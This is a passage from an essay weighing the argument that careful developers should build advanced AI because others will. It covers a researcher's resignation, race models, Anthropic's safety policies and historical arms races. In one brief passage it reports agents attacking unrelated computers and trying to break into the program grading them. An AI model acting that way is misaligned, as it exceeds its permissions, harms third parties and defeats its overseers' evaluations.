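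Coxon gave his reasons in the full thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces in Turkish. He thought many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed the risk to civilization, while people at Anthropic understood it well but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to build advanced AI first. He called this an arrogant gamble that a private company had no right to start, and argued that it would take extraordinary confidence to conclude that no better path was available. He thought recent security incidents had made it easier for American companies to agree on a pace of development, although preventing a global race might require a sacrifice as large as a temporary ban on improving models. He ended by asking researchers whether they should keep their heads down because it was happening anyway, or use the moment to demand different conditions.

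The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, drawing on an interview he gave to Axios, reports that Coxon had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead. He worried that pressure to move fast would lead the company to do so later, and said that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China could be used to justify pushing ahead. He had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before he would have received any of its shares. Giving up those shares makes his sincerity easier to believe, though he still owned shares in OpenAI.

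Several colleagues who stayed agreed with Coxon about the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at over 10 percent. He believed the company was trying its best but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He later clarified that he considered today's models low risk and worried about future ones that improve themselves, according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* (2026). Dario Amodei wrote that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published a plan to keep building, according to paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026).

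ABC Color's *Políticos y expertos alertan de riesgos de la IA* (2026) reports that Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said developers carry on because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are competing with less responsible developers. Only the belief about rivals fits the example of the ten companies. If Marks is right, a promise by every rival to stop would remove that reason but leave the commercial incentives. However, he was describing the industry in general and didn't say how much each reason mattered.

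Coxon and Hubinger may both have chosen well, because they had different jobs. 80,000 Hours offers a rule of thumb for people who want to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe: avoid work whose main effect is to speed up progress toward transformative AI. Its impression is that scaling up models does this most, and pretraining is where most scaling had taken place. It recommends avoiding the great majority of roles at these companies, including sales and communications, unless one has a great deal of trust in the company's leaders. But it thinks some jobs in alignment, security and governance are among the best available for lowering the risk, even at a company that is making things worse overall. (Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the organization's largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, as 80,000 Hours discloses.)

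This advice distinguishes the two jobs better than the replaceability argument, since both men were replaceable to some degree. It doesn't fully answer Coxon, who also questioned the plan of racing to solve alignment in time. If alignment research makes models more useful and reassures investors, it also speeds up the race. 80,000 Hours accepts that this happens, but guesses that much alignment research lowers the risk on balance.

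80,000 Hours warns that colleagues at an AI company can change a person's views and that high pay makes it hard to leave, so anyone who takes a job there should be financially and psychologically ready to quit. Some people hope to push a company to act ethically from within, but 80,000 Hours thinks this shouldn't be a main reason for joining.

Coxon's departure probably did little to slow Anthropic directly, since one researcher is a small part of a large company. Its side effects may have been greater. Glover thought a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could matter a lot, but most people attract too little attention. Coxon was almost unknown, but his thread had 169 million views within days, according to paddo. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar cited it in support of their bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development.

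There is less evidence of a spiral. El Observador's *La lista de investigadores que dejaron OpenAI y Anthropic con advertencias públicas* (2026) lists eleven earlier departures from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the race continued after each one. The list begins with the people who left OpenAI over safety and founded Anthropic, which gave OpenAI another competitor.

Whether Coxon was right to leave is a separate question from whether he deserves admiration, and Glover warned that people confuse the two. Someone can admire a researcher for giving up a fortune on principle and still think he would have done more good by moving to a safety team.

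### Permitted, required, and best to lead

People who say "someone else will build it" may be concluding that it is permissible for them to take part, that they ought to take part, or that they should try to lead. The second and third conclusions need much more support than the first.

If a replacement would do exactly the same work at the same speed, and no side effects matter, a consequentialist has no reason either to oppose taking part or to recommend it. So on its own, the replaceability argument shows at most that taking part is permissible, and someone who thinks the work is wrong in itself will reject even that conclusion.

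A consequentialist can conclude that George *ought* to take the job only if his rival would also do more harm in it. The corresponding claim about AI is that someone else will build it *worse*. The argument also works only if the careful person has nothing better to do with their time. George had hardly any other options in 1973, but a worried AI researcher in 2026 can work for a government institute, a university or a nonprofit that tests models.

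George's case does not support the conclusion that careful people should lead, because he does good by working slowly. Nobody thinks he should work hard to make his laboratory the first to develop chemical weapons. A company that followed his example would take up staff and chips that faster companies wanted, then work slowly. Proponents of the inevitability argument recommend speed, so they have to show that a careful company does enough good by leading to make up for any time everyone else loses as a result.

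George also differs from the founders of an AI company in that he would fill an existing post, which would keep his rival out of it. Anthropic's founders didn't displace OpenAI when they started their company in 2021. A new company draws some researchers, investment and chips away from its competitors, which may slow them a little, but it may also alarm them into hurrying, as the rumor about Anthropic's chatbot apparently did in 2022.

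The excuse fits an established company better, because its rivals are close behind, but "no difference" is still an exaggeration. If a leading company's departure delayed the frontier by four to twelve months, the delay would lower the risk by 2 to 6 points, at the invented rate of half a point a month. To justify staying in the lead, the company would have to reduce the risk by at least that much through its own carefulness.

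## Does a careful developer at the front lower the risk?

By leading, a careful company has to remove more risk than it adds by speeding everybody up. Suppose a careful group is deciding whether to start building AGI. If it stays out, the risk of catastrophe is

*q* × *r*

where *q* is the chance that anybody builds AGI and *r* is the risk if they do. If the group joins, the risk becomes

*Q* × [*s* × *c* + (1 − *s*) × (*r* + *d*)]

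Here *Q* is the new chance that anybody builds AGI, *s* is the chance that the careful group gets there first, and *c* is the risk if it does. If another developer gets there first, the risk is *r* plus *d*, the danger added because the group's entry made everyone hurry and left less time to prepare. (The letters *q* and *c* meant other things in the earlier inequality.)

The table takes *r* as 20 percent, *c* as 10 percent and *s* as 30 percent.

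| Chance that anybody builds AGI | Added risk from lost time, *d* | Risk if the group stays out | Risk if it joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% either way | 3 points | 20% | 19.1% |
| 100% either way | 5 points | 20% | 20.5% |
| 80% if it stays out, 95% if it joins | 3 points | 16% | 18.1% |

These numbers are only illustrative, and the model leaves out the benefits of AI, which many people would accept some risk to get.

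In the first row, the careful group halves the risk when it wins, but it loses seven times in ten, so the overall risk falls by less than one point. The gain disappears once *d* passes about 4.3 points. In the third row, joining does harm because it makes AGI more likely. With *d* at 3 points, raising the chance of AGI from 80 to 84 percent would be enough to cancel the gain. This effect matters to someone who hopes to prevent AGI, though someone who is sure that AGI is coming can ignore it.

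The model favors the careful group by assuming that lost time makes only other developers' projects more dangerous. If the group's own project also carries the extra 3 points, joining gives a risk of exactly 20 percent, no better than staying out. The model also holds *c* fixed. If pressure from rivals raised the group's own risk from 10 to 15 percent, joining would give 20.6 percent. But the group could also make its rivals safer. If they copied practices that cut their risk by 4 points, joining would give 16.3 percent, and it would lower the risk a little even if the group had no chance of winning. The result therefore depends heavily on how much care developers give up when they compete and how much they copy from one another.

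### How much safety competitors give up

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of how a race can make developers less careful. Several teams race to build the first AI. Each has a capability between 0 and a maximum *µ*, with every value equally likely, and each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 70 percent chance that the AI works and a 30 percent chance of disaster.

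In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose all *n* teams have chosen the same safety level, and one considers lowering its own by a tiny amount *ε*.

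- Its chance of winning rises by *ε* ÷ *µ*. Beating a rival, rather than losing to it, is worth *e* times the safety level, because the prize exists only if the AI works. The expected gain is therefore *ε* × *e* × safety ÷ *µ*.
- The team would have won anyway one time in *n*, and in those cases it has added *ε* to the chance of disaster. The expected loss is *ε* ÷ *n*.

Teams keep cutting until the gain no longer exceeds the loss, which happens when

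safety = *µ* ÷ (*e* × *n*)

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. With *µ* at 2 and full enmity, two teams take every precaution, but five teams choose a safety level of only 0.4 and so run a 60 percent risk of disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the cases in which teams know their own capability or everybody's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster when *µ* is 2:

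| What each team knows | Two teams, full enmity | Five teams, full enmity | Two teams, half enmity | Five teams, half enmity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when every team can see the others' capabilities. The strongest team then always wins, and it needs to go only fast enough that no other team can catch it. Its safety level equals its lead divided by the level of enmity, *e*. At full enmity, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70 percent risk. AI companies today are probably closest to the bottom row, since they release models often and publish the test scores. The formula supports Amodei's claim that a lead can give a developer time for care, but it also implies that a narrow lead gives very little.

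Adding teams raises the risk throughout this table, which seems to count against a careful group joining. (Extra teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than precautions.) But the comparison is a little unfair, because all the teams in the model have the same motives, while proponents of the inevitability argument claim that some developers are more careful than others.

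In this model, a team most naturally becomes more careful by having less enmity, since a team that doesn't mind losing gains nothing by cutting corners. This is awkward for the inevitability argument because Premise 3 is that the outcome depends on who builds AI, and the more strongly a team believes this, the worse it will think a rival's victory would be. OpenAI's founders, who feared that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", had high enmity in this sense. A team can be careful for other reasons, such as thinking that a disaster is more likely than its rivals do, but distrusting its rivals gives it a reason to hurry.

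### Rejecting the race on the racers' own terms

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote about countries, but most of their reasoning applies to companies too. They grant supporters of racing that AGI is feasible soon, that it will give whoever controls it enough power to dominate everybody else, that national security depends on who controls it, and that other countries are racing or will. They argue that racing is still a bad idea.

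One of their reasons is that even perfect alignment would not prevent catastrophes that don't involve AI disobeying anyone, such as a frightened rival starting a war. AI could also make nuclear war more likely by helping one side find the other's submarines and missiles. People would have to manage these dangers largely through treaties, laws and new institutions, which take time however good the technology is.

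They also argue that racing undermines safety research. Much of this research tests whether a model is dangerous, and a bad result is useful only if the developer can then hold the model back, which is harder in a race. Racing also leaves less time for research. If it doubles the speed of progress, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a more powerful one replaces it. This is a good answer to Anthropic's 2023 argument that safety researchers need access to frontier models, because researchers also need time to study them. Supporters of racing can reply that AI will soon do much of the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that AI may help, but expect competitors to use most of their AI labor to make models more capable and to defend themselves.

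For these reasons they lower the value of a race between two countries from 2 points each to 1. They also lower the value of racing against a country that holds back from 4 points to 3, the same as when neither races, because a small lead may not let anyone dominate, a rival can steal the model, and a desperate rival might sabotage or bomb the data center. They conclude that racing is no longer always the best choice.

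With these numbers, that conclusion only barely holds. Racing and holding back are equally good if the rival holds back, but if the rival races, racing gives 1 point and holding back gives 0. Racing is therefore the better choice if there is any chance that the rival will race, provided that one country's choice doesn't affect the other's.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a country's decision to race affects whether its rival races, and their case depends heavily on this. A country that races may convince its rival that it has to race too, while one that holds back can offer an agreement or threaten to retaliate. Suppose the rival is 90 percent likely to race against a country that races. Racing is then worth 1.2 points on average, and holding back is worth more only if it brings the rival's chance of racing below 60 percent. They warn readers not to put much weight on their numbers beyond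 the order, so this threshold is only an illustration. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless.

Most of the evidence that AI companies respond to their rivals shows them speeding up. A false rumor about Anthropic apparently hurried OpenAI into releasing ChatGPT, and that release then alarmed Google. There is less evidence that one company's restraint makes another hold back.

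### How long a lead a careful leader needs

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each decide whether to race toward superintelligence or pause, and gives conditions under which restraint would be in a state's own interest. The model comes from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. Dung co-wrote the paper, and the institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so this is not wholly independent support for his earlier paper.

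A state that wins safely gets 1, and its rival gets 1 minus the winner's advantage, which ranges from 0 to 1. In a catastrophe, both states lose *C*, which can be much greater than the value of winning. The chance of catastrophe is zero if the winner paused and 15 percent if it raced, a figure that Roussel and colleagues based on surveys of AI researchers. The other two variables are the gap in capability between the states and how uncertain it is that anyone can build superintelligence. Depending on these values, the states end up in one of four situations.

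| Outcome | What the leader does | What the follower does | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Pauses | Pauses | Each fears catastrophe more than losing |
| Trust | Pauses if the follower will | Pauses if the leader will | Both prefer a shared pause, but each fears pausing alone |
| Subversion | Pauses | Races | The leader expects to win anyway, while the follower sees a small chance to overtake |
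| Preemption | Races | Races | Each fears losing more than catastrophe |

The formulas in the paper's appendix show how bad a catastrophe has to be to change what the two states do. If the states are level, the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low, both race when *C* is less than about 1.6 times the value of winning. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in the Trust situation, and above 8.9 times each pauses whatever the other does. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, these thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. A government that took human extinction seriously would presumably put *C* far above 9 times the value of winning, but one that doubted the danger might put it below the value of winning.

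In the same model, one careful developer lowers the risk of catastrophe much more if it has a long lead. If two equal states both race, the risk is 15 percent. If one of them pauses alone, the other usually wins, and the risk falls only to about 12 percent. But suppose one state is so far ahead that it would win 90 percent of the time if both made the same choice. If that state pauses and the other races, the leader still wins about two times in three, and the risk falls to 5 percent.

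In this model, a state that pauses can still build superintelligence first, only more slowly and with no risk of catastrophe. That assumption is generous to pausing, because real caution is unlikely to remove all the danger and a developer that actually stopped couldn't build superintelligence first. Roussel and colleagues also leave out third competitors, which they expect would make pausing less attractive.

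Aditya Sinha, in *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express, applied the model to a September 2026 essay in which Amodei proposed slowing American developers while tightening chip controls on China. Sinha called the essay a "Subversion document" and correctly pointed out that chip controls don't give the follower a reason to stop. In the model, a wider gap makes the follower more willing to gamble, but the gamble is also more likely to fail. If the leader would win 99 percent of equal contests, the risk when it pauses alone is under 1 percent.

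Other theorists doubt that fear of catastrophe can stop a race at all. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players deploy early however large the shared disaster would be. For example, a developer may think a rival will deploy dangerous AI anyway. If joining in doesn't change the chance of disaster, the size of the disaster doesn't affect the developer's decision, and only the prize does. Roussel and colleagues get a different answer because a state that pauses in their model has some chance of winning safely. Believing premise 2 of the inevitability argument, that abstaining would change very little, therefore tends to push people toward the more dangerous kind of race.

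### The race to the top

None of these models lets one developer's good practices spread to the others, though Amodei says spreading them is Anthropic's purpose. Amodei (2026) defended this strategy, which he calls the race to the top, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* at the end of November 2026. Anthropic is supposed to show that responsible practices are possible, then use competition for staff, customers and good publicity to push other companies into adopting them. Amodei denied that the strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

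Amodei gave an example from hiring. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He wrote that after a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. This is believable, but Amodei is the only source for it, and a company can take an interest in a practice without adopting it. Zvi Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates name the practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give the other companies a false idea of why people turn them down.

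If the race to the top works, it lowers *r*, the risk when somebody else wins, so Anthropic could do good without being first. Amodei accepts this. He wrote that the strategy works to some extent, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading, and he admitted that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Anthropic therefore needs separate arguments for being in the industry and for leading it. Leading is worthwhile only if the further improvement in rivals' safety outweighs the harm from speeding them up further. Amodei estimated neither effect, though he said that Anthropic's record validates the strategy.

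Anthropic hasn't always been comfortable with coming second. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin's list of criticisms includes an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place", as Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Mowshowitz argues that a company racing on both safety and capabilities draws its rivals into both races. He thinks this is a bad trade-off if even Anthropic's standards are far too low for superintelligence, and he points out that a company could race to the top on safety from second place.

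### What rivals copied

The written safety framework is the clearest case of copying. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for when it would develop and release more powerful models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced frameworks within a year, and California and New York later wrote the idea into law. Anthropic counted this as a success when it reviewed the policy in 2026, and Mowshowitz agreed in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it was an important one. But Britain held the first global AI safety summit about six weeks after Anthropic published its policy, so the other companies had additional reasons to write frameworks.

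The laws may also have weakened the company frameworks they copied. Calvin complained that Anthropic was the first company to write a separate, weaker framework to satisfy the law, and that it contains nothing binding about how the company uses models internally. Mowshowitz takes this as evidence that a company can write one framework for the regulator and another that it means to follow.

In a more recent case, Amodei promised in September 2026 to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with much the same access as employees. The newsletter writer Alberto noted in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman soon announced OpenAI would do the same. This is a strong example of what Amodei describes, and it is easier to trace because a direct competitor accepted the same unwelcome practice within days. But according to Mowshowitz, neither company has given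 evaluators the full access it promised, because both have trade secrets to protect.

Amodei also defends Anthropic by listing choices that lost it money or slowed it down. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), he told critics in October that the company had held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away customers under Chinese control. He also mentioned its strict filters on biological questions, its support for California's safety law and its dispute with the Department of War. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that he said the Mythos delay had probably used up a significant part of a lead of several months. The delay matches what the leader does in Armstrong and colleagues' model when it uses its lead for safety, and it is the best evidence that Anthropic sometimes behaves as premise 4 requires. But delaying a release doesn't necessarily slow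 a company's own research, so the four months may have done more to protect against misuse than to provide time to solve alignment.

Calvin's list describes the same company speeding up. Anthropic has made deals for $500 billion of computing power, set up a team to design its own chips, and spent heavily on using AI to accelerate AI research, where Claude now leads 26 percent of development tasks. Both lists can be accurate. In the risk model, Amodei's list is mostly evidence about *c* and Calvin's is mostly evidence about *d*. Nobody has the common measure needed to tell which effect is larger.

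### The promise Anthropic withdrew

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if its models became too capable for it to keep them safe. In February 2026 it published a third version without that promise. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. He argued that the world would be no safer if one company paused while the others moved ahead quickly.

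The new policy includes a published roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic grades itself on and can change, and a report every three to six months on the risks of its models. Senior executives and the board can veto large advances in capability. Anthropic lists what it will do on its own separately from what it thinks every developer should have to do. Mowshowitz finds this odd, because if safety requires the second list, a company that does only the first is by its own account not doing enough. He calls the policy a plan rather than a set of commitments.

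Holden Karnofsky, who supported the change, thinks making such specific commitments was a mistake. Critics give Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to break the promise. Kaplan's reasoning is correct if premise 2 is true. A company that pauses while several equally capable rivals continue gives up its chance of winning, *s*, and barely delays AGI.

But the old promise applied only when Anthropic could no longer make its models safe. By then *c* would have risen toward *r*, and a victory for Anthropic would be hardly better than one for anyone else. The argument for a careful developer at the front would then give no reason to stay there. Kaplan could answer that Anthropic might still be somewhat safer than its rivals, or that it would lose its influence over them by stopping. Both replies are reasonable, but he would then be defending Anthropic as less dangerous than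 its rivals, which is a much weaker claim than that it is careful.

The change also bears on whether a careful developer stays careful, because the company itself gave competition as the reason. Tech Trenches, a newsletter generally hostile to Anthropic, notes that the company was worth about $4 billion when it made the promise and $380 billion when it dropped it, but sensibly doesn't claim that one caused the other. Its better point is that nobody had to act in bad faith for the most cautious of the leading companies to remove its strictest rule, because the reasons made sense given what its rivals were doing.

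In October 2024 Anthropic added a footnote to its safety policy saying it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent measures. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may have reached this position independently, but rivals can copy each other's exceptions as easily as their safeguards. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that competition driving a race to the bottom "is very real".

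Going public has probably added to the pressure on Anthropic to move fast, because shareholders are another group with a reason to prefer speed. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue, though it also said it had chosen to delay training a new model. The Week's *Anthropic* quotes a columnist who compares the company to Facebook, though only as an analogy. Facebook kept talking about its mission after its 2012 share offering while it found new ways to keep users scrolling.

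### How much of a lead would be left?

CA23 published a long critique, *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), on LessWrong the day before Amodei's essay appeared. CA23 infers the company's plan from its behavior. In this account, Anthropic races to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pauses and spends its lead on alignment research. It then completes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, and gambles on a pivotal act, a decisive step that would stop anyone else from causing a catastrophe. This is an outsider's interpretation, and it differs considerably from Amodei's account of leading by example.

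CA23 thinks the plan is deeply flawed but grants Anthropic a good deal:

- Lasting safety from extinction is very hard to achieve, and this is one of the few complete plans for getting there.
- If the risk of misaligned AI is negligible, the plan might be the best one.
- People today are not especially moral, which could be a reason for Anthropic to gather power.
- Anthropic's models misbehave less in ordinary use than OpenAI's do.
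- Commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy.
- Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices, compared with what they would have done without it.

The last of these is valuable support for the race to the top because it comes from a critic. The second supports the argument less than it seems to, since people who think the risk is negligible don't need a careful developer to go first. The claim about the models' behavior matters because premise 4 holds only if *c* is lower than *r*. According to METR, in the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents did attack unrelated computers and try to break into the program that was grading them. But Claude has broken into strangers' systems too, and Anthropic at first told Congress in a letter that this was best understood as a consequence of misconfiguration. It later walked the letter back. Good behavior in today's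 models is also limited evidence about superintelligence, which Anthropic's own head of alignment science says the company doesn't yet know how to align.

CA23's first objection is that Anthropic will probably lead by less than a month when it matters. That would be a serious problem in both formal models, where a leader needs a wide margin to be very cautious. A pause that short would also make up for little acceleration. If a company brings the whole field forward by six months and then pauses for one, it restores only a sixth of the lost time. Anthropic could reply that the last month is worth more than an earlier one, because researchers would have much more powerful models to study and to help them. That may be true, but the last month would have to be worth six earlier ones to make up for the acceleration. Anthropic's better hope is to lengthen the pause by getting its rivals to join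 it.

The blogger Scott Alexander defends careful developers on different grounds. He supports a worldwide pause but thinks it probably won't happen, so much of humanity's chance of survival lies in futures where the race continues. In those futures, it helps if the leaders and staff of the companies at the front care about alignment. He therefore opposes urging such companies to stop alone, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Mowshowitz disagrees, and thinks that people who resign and raise the alarm plainly achieve something. In the risk model, Alexander assumes that *Q* is close to *q* and that careful people lower *c*. His case for keeping alignment researchers inside these companies is strong, but his case for keeping the companies at full speed is weaker because speed makes *d* large.

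In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, So8res (2026) is unsure whether it can be moral to build something that threatens everyone on the grounds that competitors would build it less safely. But So8res is confident that anyone who does so has a greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to make building it necessary. By June 2026 Anthropic had said it would slow down if every rival did the same, and in November Amodei proposed legal speed limits for the whole industry. Tech Trenches dismissed the June pledge, arguing that Anthropic would never have to keep it because some rival would always refuse.

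## Were earlier technology races real, and is this one?

Anthropic cited its competitors' speed when it dropped its promise to pause, and Amodei says democracies can't stop because authoritarian states, above all China, would carry on. Both reasons depend on the rival really being in a race. Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* (2022) describes two occasions when brilliant, well-meaning people wrongly believed that a totalitarian enemy was racing them.

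### The German bomb

In December 1938, chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, had kept his idea of a chain reaction secret since 1933. He now feared that Hitler would get a bomb first, and in August 1939 he and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt. They had some evidence, since the discovery was German and Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. Germany did have a uranium project by then, so the fear was reasonable. Roosevelt approved an atomic program in October 1941, and in its most expensive year the Manhattan Project took 0.4 percent of American economic output.

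In June 1942 Germany decided against a full-scale atomic bomb program, for three reasons according to Belfield. The physicists and Albert Speer, the armaments minister, thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Other weapons needed the materials and workers. Werner Heisenberg, the leading scientist on the project, couldn't rule out that the explosion would set fire to the atmosphere.

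Belfield says the American effort rested on a mistake, but it became a mistake only in June 1942, when Germany decided against a full-scale bomb program. Roosevelt had approved the American program before then, but nearly all the money was spent afterward. If the Americans had learned of the German decision that summer, they would have known that nobody was close behind before they had built any of their giant plants. They might have built them anyway, since they were also at war with Japan.

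Wartime secrecy hid the German decision from the Allies for more than two years. In November 1944 American investigators in Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Joseph Rotblat was a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bomb. That fall a British colleague told him there was no German program to deter, and he resigned, the only scientist to leave for that reason. Belfield quotes Daniel Ellsberg as saying that officials threatened to deport Rotblat if he told his colleagues why he was leaving.

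Secrecy doesn't fully explain why the others stayed. A reader commenting on Belfield's essay points out that they could have learned what Rotblat knew. Rotblat recalled in 1985 that the reason he heard most often was scientific curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others hoped that it would save American lives in the war with Japan. By then the project had staff and factories, and the war with Japan gave it a reason to continue without the German threat. In July 1945 Szilard and about 70 other scientists signed a petition to limit the bomb's use, but it never reached President Truman.

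Belfield thinks the scientists may have brought nuclear weapons forward by about a decade, because a peacetime government would have found it hard to justify spending so much. This is plausible but very uncertain, since the Cold War might have justified the spending within a few years.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear weapon to the United States. In October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. The United States didn't fully match the missile test until November 1958. The Gaither Report, a secret report to President Eisenhower, warned in November 1957 of a coming Soviet lead in missiles. The Air Force and the CIA expected several hundred Soviet ICBMs by 1960 or 1961, or possibly by 1959 if the Soviets made a crash effort. That many could have destroyed most American bombers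 on the ground and left the country unable to retaliate.

Ellsberg was then a young analyst at RAND, a research institute that advised the Air Force. He worked 70-hour weeks on preventing a surprise attack and didn't join the generous pension plan because he doubted that he would live to collect. In 1961 he learned from a new intelligence estimate that the Soviets had four ICBMs, all at one site, while the United States had about 40. (The estimate of September 1961, since declassified, gives a range of 10 to 25 launchers. On either figure the Americans were ahead.)

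The number also changed Ellsberg's view of Soviet intentions. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had boasted of turning out missiles "like sausages", but he was bluffing. The Soviets could have built far more missiles in the years after their first test, when a surprise attack might have worked, and had chosen not to. Ellsberg concluded that this choice all but disproved the premise that they were pursuing world conquest as Hitler had.

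American analysts had assumed the Soviets were building as many missiles as they could. The Soviets had tested a missile first, and a country that could build one could presumably build hundreds. Army and Navy intelligence officers had doubted the high estimates, but other officials sidelined them. Secret Air Force figures made Ellsberg and his colleagues both more confident and more mistaken than an outsider would have been. Satellite photographs helped settle the matter, but the government classified the new estimate above top secret, so most people who believed in the missile gap continued to do so.

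In October 1961 a Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, made a speech to show the Soviets that the Americans knew they were ahead. Belfield thinks the speech humiliated Khrushchev and may have contributed to the Cuban missile crisis a year later. He also treats the Soviet test of the largest bomb ever exploded, nine days after the speech, as a response to it, but this is doubtful because Khrushchev had announced the test before the speech.

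The United States kept building missiles after learning that the race analysts had imagined in 1958 did not exist. By 1967 it had more than 1,000 ICBMs. The race became real in the late 1960s as the Soviets built up their own force, and they had overtaken the Americans by about 1970.

### The Soviet Union built both bombs

The strongest reply to Belfield is that the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, though American intelligence had expected it to need about a decade. Governments can underestimate a rival as well as overestimate one. Belfield's two cases can't show how often a feared race is imaginary, since he chose them as examples of imaginary races.

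*Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* (2023) argues that the bomb "truly was inevitable", because scientists in Germany, France, Russia, Japan, Britain and the United States all saw that it was possible once they knew about fission. This is good evidence that somebody would eventually have built one. But only the United States, with British help, had done so by 1945. Ord (2022) sets out the scientific, engineering and political requirements for building the bomb and gives many examples of countries that failed to meet them.

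The historian Philip Zelikow considers the bomb of 1945 highly contingent, and the chronology largely supports that view. In 1941 a British committee concluded that a bomb was feasible, but the chairman of the American uranium committee locked the British report in his safe. The Americans began to hurry only after Mark Oliphant, a physicist based in Britain, flew over that August to press the case. The first test came in July 1945, a month before Japan surrendered. If the program had started six months later, the war might have ended before the bomb was ready, and Congress might have questioned the cost of finishing it. Circumstances like these affected when the bomb was built much more than whether one could be built.

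The American program also helped produce its Soviet rival. In 1942 a Soviet physicist, Georgy Flerov, noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on fission, and he wrote to Stalin that this silence meant they were working on a bomb. Spies then supplied the details. The Soviet project remained small until Hiroshima proved that a bomb would work, and Stalin ordered a full-scale effort two weeks later. The first Soviet bomb closely copied an American design. Copying probably saved about two years, since Soviet physicists had a better design of their own, which they tested in 1951.

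Belfield wonders whether countries could have agreed to control the bomb if it had arrived after Stalin's death in March 1953. The Soviet program alone would have had to finish about three and a half years later than it did. Without spies, it might have taken a year or two longer, according to an estimate Bostrom takes from Holloway. The lack of an American example would have had to account for the other year and a half to two and a half years. That seems possible, but only if the Americans had held back throughout.

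The hydrogen bomb is a harder case for advocates of restraint. In October 1949 a committee of scientists led by Oppenheimer advised the United States not to develop one. Truman overruled them in January 1950. The Americans tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviets tested a partial version in 1953 and a full one in 1955. But Soviet physicists had begun working on the idea before Truman's decision, partly because spies had reported American interest in it. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet weapon, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness and gone ahead.

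Belfield mentions a case that supports Sakharov's point. In 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States was giving up biological weapons, and it destroyed its stocks. The Soviets assumed the Americans were cheating and built the largest biological weapons program in history. For Belfield this is another imaginary race, because the Soviets had no competitor, but also a warning that a country can hold back, say so publicly and still not be believed.

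### What China's government is trying to do

American politicians of both parties talk about AI as a race against China. In his farewell address in January 2025, President Biden said that "America — not China — must lead the world" in developing AI. Senators from both parties have since said that the country has to beat China, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) records. The Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI Action Plan. In September 2026 Trump posted that the United States was leading China and would keep leading.

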